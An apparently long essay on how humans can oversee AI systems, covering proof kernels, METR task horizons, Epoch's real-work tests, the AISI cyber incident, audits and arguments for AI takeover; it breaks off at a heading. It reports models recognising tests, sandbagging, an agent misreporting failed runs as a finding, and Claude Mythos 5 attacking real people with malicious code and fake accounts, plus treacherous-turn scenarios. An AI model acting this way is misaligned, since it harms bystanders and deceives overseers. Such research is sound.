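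An independent kernel called nanoda should have caught this, but a week-old version also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated flaw. De Moura reports that newer versions of nanoda had already fixed that flaw, and that Lean's developers posted a repair for Lean's flaw an hour after receiving a report of it. Kumar thought the disproof had passed both checkers by accident, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

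Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compared having a second kernel to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it won't start. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura cited several. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

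Checking a proof with several kernels gives less protection against an AI system than against accidents. If two kernels each miss one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in a million. But that rate applies to false proofs drawn at random, and an AI system that searches for weaknesses may look for one that both kernels accept.

Lean's developers have since replaced some of this trust with proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains one. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the assurance slightly circular. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce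 errors, so the developers made a version in another programming language. The communities that certified the Riemann proof used both.

People therefore have to trust only a little compared with 17 million lines, including the rules of the logic, the hardware, and the assumption that quite different programs are unlikely to share a fault.

### Belief without insight

Philosophers had already considered how anyone can trust a calculation that nobody can follow. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every part of it that affects whether its result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those parts.

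By this definition, the long Riemann proof is opaque to any one reader, although a person can inspect any single step. A person can also inspect any weight in a neural network, but cannot judge a single weight right or wrong, as they can a step in a proof. Claude's search for the proof was also opaque, but this did not affect the result because the kernels checked only what the search produced.

Writing about computer simulations, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning it usually gives correct results. Their evidence for reliability includes tests of the software, results that stay stable when assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. None of this requires understanding each step, and people already rely on thermometers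 and pocket calculators in this way.

However, reliability is a property of a type of process applied to a type of case, and somebody has to decide which types to use. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection against reliabilism in 1998. Suppose a program has given 3,000 correct answers and no wrong ones. We can then be 95 percent confident that its error rate on cases from the same population is below about 0.1 percent. The record supports no such limit for a different population. KataGo, for example, had an excellent record at Go, but people who looked for positions that normal play did not produce found some where it failed.

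The objection is weaker against a proof checker, which applies the same few rules to a theorem about groups as to a theorem about primes. It still has some force, because the Collatz disproof triggered the flaw in Lean's kernel with a kind of input that ordinary users never produce.

A reliable proof checker can also justify only the belief that a theorem is true, and mathematicians want more than that from a proof. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing the direct experience of understanding. That loss matters less to an overseer who needs to know only whether a theorem is true.

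### Protein shapes

A proof checker cannot verify predictions about the physical world, but experiments can test some of them one at a time. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape from their order. In a contest held every two years, the organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so contestants cannot look up the answers. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's typical error was about the width of an atom, roughly a third of the next best entry's.

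Experiments can test AlphaFold's predictions without anyone understanding the network, but each experiment confirms only one protein's shape and may take months. By 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predicted shapes, about a thousand times as many as experiments had determined. For most of them, biologists rely on AlphaFold's track record and its own confidence estimates.

Those estimates help but don't replace measurement. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that many fitted remarkably well, but some differed even where the confidence scores were high. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. This approach suits a biologist who can test a predicted shape before designing a drug to fit it.

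### Claims without a comparable checker

Suppose an AI system recommends that a patient have an operation rather than wait. A laboratory may be able to confirm the diagnosis, but nobody can observe the results of both operating and waiting in the same patient. A clinical trial can show which option works better on average for similar patients, but doctors then have to decide which patients are similar, as one would expect from Conee and Feldman's objection.

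A formal proof can help with a plan that engineers can describe mathematically. They might prove in Lean that a controller keeps the pressure in a tank below a limit, given certain equations. Lean's kernel cannot check whether those equations describe the real tank, or whether anything besides pressure can go wrong. In Norbert Wiener's example of a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, a correct proof that it would do so would not have saved the owner from bankruptcy.

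Questions about a person's interests are harder still, because people may not agree on a statement to check. Two daughters deciding whether their father should move into a care home may accept every prediction about his health and safety and still disagree about how much his wish to stay at home should count. A debate between AI systems might expose a false claim about his health, but it would not give the daughters a rule for weighing his safety against his wishes. A proof assistant could not check their decision without such a rule.

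## Measuring the abilities of AI agents before trusting them, 2023–2026

When no proof checker exists for a task, people have to judge the system that will do it. They mostly rely on capability evaluations, tests meant to show what an AI system can do. In late 2026 the systems that matter most are agents, language models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

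### What a test result establishes

A capability evaluation records what a system did with particular prompts, tools and limits on computation. An agent that repairs a program during the test has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it a confusing instruction, the wrong tools or too little time. The results therefore set only a lower limit on what the system can do.

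METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center in 2023, tests agents on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try a new model on a few practice tasks and choose the software that connects it to its tools. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check whether the model had enough computation to finish and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

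An AI model's measured ability can depend heavily on the test conditions. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It could probably do about half of the tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. With written reasoning and tools, the same model can finish tasks that take people about a week. The two tests used different tasks, so the ratio between the results means little, but the second result could not have been predicted from the first. The first result also matters for oversight because it suggests how much a model can work out without leaving text for a monitor to read. The researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes without written reasoning only by the end of the decade.

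### Time horizons

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

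Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a ten-hour task and a 98 percent chance on a one-hour task. For a 99 percent chance, the task can be no longer than about 24 minutes. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might therefore be reliable enough for unsupervised use only on very short tasks. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

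The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time an agent takes, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR uses for comparison are new to the project, so a task rated at two hours might take an experienced employee much less time.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks of that length, but its reliability varied from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who could tell these tasks apart in advance could safely delegate many of them, but the horizon does not show which ones.

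| Date | Model | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | about a working week |

The first two values come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a task set that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

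### How exact the figures are

The trend is better established than any single value. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newer task set has longer tasks, but most of the figures for how long they take humans are estimates.

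In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too high or too low. A horizon of 40 hours, for example, could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

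The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add different amounts of difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

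A more basic criticism concerns the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier set had only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, and that many were the kind of cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises that AI companies deliberately train on. A rising score could therefore reflect practice on similar exercises more than a general gain in ability, even if the companies weren't trying to improve their scores.

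### How agents do at real work

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents were completing more of the work its own researchers gave them. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The curve above, with a horizon of 40 hours, would predict about 93 percent for a three-hour task. The curve's steepness is only an illustration, but a modest change in it would not explain so large a difference.

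The agents' success also varied widely by type of job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded on 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of the time at writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 percent success and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as roughly 16 and nine minutes. The ratios compare different tasks under different definitions of success, so they do not prove METR's measurements wrong, but they do show that people deciding what to delegate cannot assume that a benchmark horizon will hold for their own tasks.

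Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. Staff graded the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague, and 100 percent meant that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65 percent in the October round. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those results if an employee had submitted it.

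In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their response length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusions would have been misled, and could have found the mistake only by examining how the agent had set up the experiment.

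In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which casts doubt on any plan to have AI systems grade each other.

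Some of the gap is likely to close. Epoch removed the task of making a simple chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that job. Progress has been slower where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, though Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard and that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. People therefore cannot yet hand over the design of good tests, which is part of an overseer's job.

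### Systems that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. But tests often look artificial, and a capable model may notice. The intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations suggested that the model had behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

Good test results are weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and never see a harmful action. If the model behaves as it would in normal use, they can be 95 percent confident that it acts harmfully in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such cases. If it recognised 900 of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3 percent. Testers usually cannot tell which runs the model recognised, or whether it recognised all of them.

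A model can also score below its ability on a test. Training may have taught it that high scores lead to restrictions, or it may have learned to decline certain requests. Testers may then mistake the failure for inability. One check is to train a copy of the model on a few correct solutions. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already. This works only for tasks that somebody can solve or mark, so it is weakest for abilities beyond those of the testers. Tools that read a model's internal states can provide more evidence, but they are not yet reliable enough to be conclusive.

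### The test that reached real people

Making a test more realistic reduces the chance that a model will recognise it as a test but increases the harm the model can do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. An agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters.

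On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these cases to its model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

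The problem appeared in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, so someone who had tried the exercise only five times would have had about a 30 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not conduct, and AISI discovered the problem from network traffic. Norbert Wiener's argument about time applies because the agents had acted before anyone could review what they were doing.

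AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation to investigate why it had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it attacked just as often when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which suggests that it did not attack because it misunderstood the situation.

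The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm real people. It often attacked even in situations where it said the attack would harm them. An overseer who questioned the model beforehand would have been told correctly about the harm and still have wrongly predicted what the model would do. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but less often.

This evidence has an unavoidable weakness. The follow-up experiments really were simulations, so the model may not have believed AISI when told that a person was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which could mean that Anthropic had improved them, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That is sensible, because Mythos 5 had reasoned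 the same way about real people.

The one-in-five rate does not apply to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. But the evaluators had not foreseen the behaviour, even though they chose the test conditions. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests and has tightened its monitoring.

### Auditing what the staff understand

Outside evaluators depend on what a company lets them see and publish. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Newsroom America reported the estimate as possibly a factor of two. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right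 to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot assess it themselves.

Another approach is to test the human overseers. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-made work will probably overwhelm overseers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. One Anthropic employee, describing days when everything breaks, said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

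In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent auditors based at the company choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They then question the staff responsible for it, who may not use AI during the meeting, much as examiners question a doctoral student. No single person has to understand everything, but somebody on the team must understand each important part:

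- **Design, process and what the code does:** thorough understanding.
- **Main findings and analysis:** good familiarity.
- **Why the model behaves as it does internally:** no more than is normal in the industry.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and anything that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release products. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that requires an AI company to show that its staff understand their work before it may continue.

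Auditors would examine only a sample of projects. If staff fail to understand 10 percent of their projects, an audit of 20 random projects has an 88 percent chance of including at least one that they don't understand. If the share is 1 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent. The method is therefore much better at finding a general decline in understanding than at finding a single dangerous exception. A team could also prepare by having an AI system explain the project. That would be harmless if the team understood it afterwards, but auditors would need to ask probing questions to tell understanding from recitation.

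The lowest requirement is realistic, since nobody can fully explain a large neural network, but it leaves out what overseers are least able to check. A team could meet it by explaining every line of its training program without knowing what the resulting model had learned.

Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage an experiment and seeing whether the company's normal checks catch the attempt. An interview cannot measure this, because staff who understand their work may still overlook a deliberate fault. The result holds only for the kinds of sabotage tested.

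### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

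As a language model reads a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product of these is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and perfect prediction would give 1. A limit could be a minimum permitted perplexity on an agreed text.

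Perplexity is cheap to measure and needs no human graders, because the text itself contains the answers. Unlike some benchmarks, it doesn't become useless once models have solved every task in a set. But perplexity alone only shows how a model compares with people at predicting text. Researchers would still have to work out which abilities models usually have at a given perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at completing tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Companies that had reached the limit would therefore have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could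 make oversight harder if such training tends to produce models like the late version of OpenAI's o3, which kept its promises mainly when it thought its grader rewarded honesty.

Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could average the model's probabilities with those of random guessing among the roughly 100,000 possible tokens. This would roughly halve the probability of each token in the example and double the perplexity to about 5.7. The model would be just as capable, because its first choice of token would stay the same. An inspector with full access could detect this, but a limit that depends on such inspections is less simple.

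These objections count against using perplexity as the only measure, but not against setting limits. Training computation has a similar weakness, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers that found scepticism about whether anyone can define effective limits for automated AI research. One researcher worried that more concrete limits are less relevant to the dangers that prompted them.

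### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of AI systems but does not limit their abilities. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, notice when something goes wrong, and override or stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify how much an overseer has to understand.

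These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties depend on a system's purpose, not its capability, so an agent that does AI research inside a company would generally fall outside them.

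## Whether the knowledge gap threatens human survival

Failures of oversight have so far done limited damage. The Uber car in Tempe killed one pedestrian, and staff quickly contained the attacks by AI agents during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026. But some researchers expect that a later failure will end human control over civilisation or kill everyone. Their argument depends on the knowledge gap and several other claims.

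### The argument step by step

Authors put the argument in different ways, but most versions need five premises:

1. AI systems will know things that their overseers neither know nor can readily check.
2. People will give these systems power over matters where that knowledge counts.
3. Training on human approval will reward systems for seeming right, whether or not they are right.
4. Some of the resulting errors or aims will be harmful on a vast scale.
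5. People will not correct them in time.

If all five are true, humanity could suffer an irreversible disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three such disasters: everyone might die, civilisation might collapse and never recover, or people might permanently lose their influence over the future, perhaps while living in comfort. An argument for one does not establish the others. The claim that humanity would go extinct needs the most support, because people live in so many places and conditions that some might survive even an unprecedented catastrophe.

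The knowledge gap supplies only the first premise. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related gap, G, between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them:

G = C_AI − C_control

Neither capability nor control has an agreed scale, so the formula is only shorthand, but it shows why a growing gap need not be dangerous. If capability rises from 10 to 20 while control rises from 30 to 35, G grows from −20 to −15, but control exceeds capability throughout. A gap can also be unsafe without growing, if capability exceeds control from the start.

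Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that humanity faces an existential threat if an AI system replaces the goal people gave it with a detrimental one. That follows only if the system also has the means to pursue the new goal and nobody stops it. For example, a chess program that acquired a worse goal would lose games but would not threaten human survival, because all it can do is choose moves.

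The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to put a number on each step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what power would do for them. Each probability in his estimate assumes that the claims above it are true:

| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability |
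|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

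Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. If someone now treats the first two claims as settled and keeps the other four probabilities the same, the result is also about 10 percent.

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and small disagreements about the individual claims add up. If the third, fourth and fifth claims each had a probability of 80 percent, his overall estimate would be about 25 percent. At 20 percent each, it would be 0.4 percent. Two people can therefore agree that AI systems contain knowledge nobody can check and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of about sixty.

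### The sudden route

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied most on the claim that correction will come too late. He argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. While such a system is weak, its best plan is to cooperate, because people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to win, it can stop cooperating, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. The main thing overseers don't know in this scenario is how the system would act if they couldn't stop it.

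A system can pass tests misleadingly without planning anything. Carlsmith repeats an account of how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, Ofria measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Because this selected for slow copying only during the test, the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria disguised the test by varying its conditions, the organisms evolved to copy faster only some of the time, so some of them still passed. The organisms could do no harm, however, and Ofria noticed both adaptations.

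Carlsmith gives three reasons why capable agents may be harder to make safe than bridges or aircraft. People may not understand the agents well enough to predict their behaviour. The agents may have a reason to deceive whoever tests them. And the harm from a mistake may spread, as a virus does after escaping from a laboratory, whereas the harm from a collapsed bridge stays local. He doubts that a full account of an agent's mechanism would be enough to predict its behaviour, because a much more capable planner might still choose options that no person had considered.

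Paul Christiano, who later wrote about the vault and the diamond, emphasized training more in *What failure looks like* (2019). He pointed out that a system that wants influence has a good reason to score well, because developers give more influence to systems that score well. If developers favour systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. To weed out influence-seeking systems, people or their tools need to know more than the systems do, and a knowledge gap removes that advantage.

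Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason for hope, he thought, was that developers change systems gradually, so they may get roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to behave well. If they don't, he expected the breakdown to come during a war, a cyberattack or some other shock, when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. If people had caught every small failure until then, they might have had no medium-sized failure to warn them.

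Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat harmful aims as close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without designing their aims, so those aims will differ from what the developers intended. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence, a system far more able than people at almost everything, would kill everyone as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends. They add that developers could test their safety methods only on weaker systems, and the methods would then have to work the first time on a system able to overpower humanity.

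The comparison with evolution supports the claim that aims can drift, but not that they almost always drift disastrously. Evolution had no overseer, but developers can examine a system, retrain it and decide what to use it for. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the common comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on people, by noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Researchers who know the technical methods well disagree about how much this control helps. In an August 2026 debate published by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that making superintelligence safe was beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate as a form of oversight, signalled strong disagreement.

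### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano had become much more worried by the time he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant that AI systems would make the decisions that people now make, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

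A few days later, Christiano gave figures for a shorter period in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three at the current pace. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the last two figures imply a more than 30 percent chance that building it that soon would lead to a takeover.

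Christiano's reasons match several of the premises. He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, argued that training on human ratings, a method Christiano had helped to invent, rewards a high score and not real help (*'Sock puppets'*, Field, 2026). He also explained why people might fail to correct a system in time. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he describes a system that recruits human allies and exploits conflicts between governments and companies. If a government then tried to shut AI down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

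Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In a statement at the time, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His knowledge of the methods and the companies makes the warning worth taking seriously, but his numbers are judgements that nobody can derive from an experiment.

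His main example was Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the July test. The incident is good evidence that training can produce a system that harms people to finish a task, but weaker evidence that correction will fail, because staff caught the agents and stopped them. Hinton compared overseers of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. The comparison is apt if overseers have to rely on their own intelligence, but fits less well if they have proof checkers, rival AI systems and control of the power supply, although a superintelligence might find ways around those too.

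### The slow route

People could also lose control without any system turning against them. In the other half of his 2019 essay, Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. A police force that used AI to drive down complaints might suppress them. For a while, people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually, choosing measures would become too complicated, and they would automate that as well.

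This scenario depends mainly on training that rewards AI systems for seeming right. Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because many people really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would also fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put more weight on people handing over power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and ordinary people lose influence they had without voting. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, for example when companies use profits from automation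 to lobby for rules that favour more of it.

The AI systems in this account don't need harmful aims, and each could do exactly what its owner asks. The account's weak point is the claim that the loss would be permanent, because people who still have votes and property can tax automated companies or reserve decisions for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat delegation as an existential risk only when people have no realistic way to take the decisions back.

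In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that once machines make better decisions than people in many areas of life, it will no longer make sense to rely on human judgement in those areas. People who stop practising critical thinking, decision-making or even care for others may then lose these skills, and with them some of their epistemic autonomy. A knowledge gap can therefore widen even if the machine learns nothing new, because its overseers come to know less.

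The same could happen to knowledge that whole societies share. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) consider systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and change what people can find out. Such an agent might run experiments, report news or reorganise an archive, and so affect which records people can still find and understand. Marchal and colleagues warn that poorly aligned agents could pull shared knowledge away from human standards, which they call "epistemic drift", and that human peer review could become obsolete. They propose safeguards such as claims that people can test, technical records of where information came from, and protected "knowledge sanctuaries" that help people stay resilient.

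The slow and sudden routes can combine. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the danger will most likely arise in a world where very few people understand the most important fields. A takeover would be much easier there, because few people would notice the preparations or know how to run things without AI.

### Evidence that people lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths, and doctors used it in some examinations. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool, in the three months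 before its introduction and the three months after.

| Period | Examinations without AI | Share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the tool arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points would mean detecting adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

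Routine use of AI may still not be the cause. The researchers did not assign doctors to use or avoid the tool at random, and the two groups of patients may have differed. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have had less time to look. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts or whether practice reverses it.

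If the tool did cause the fall, the study is partly reassuring, because the centres could detect the loss by testing doctors without AI. An organisation that never makes its staff work without AI would have no such warning, and neither would an AI company whose staff no longer write or read most of their code.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* suggests how people might lose the habit of judging. A search engine returns documents and leaves the user to compare them, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer, so the user can skip the comparison. The article calls the result "Epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. It is plausible that users are tempted to skip the comparison, but the article does not measure how many do.

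### Two persuasion experiments

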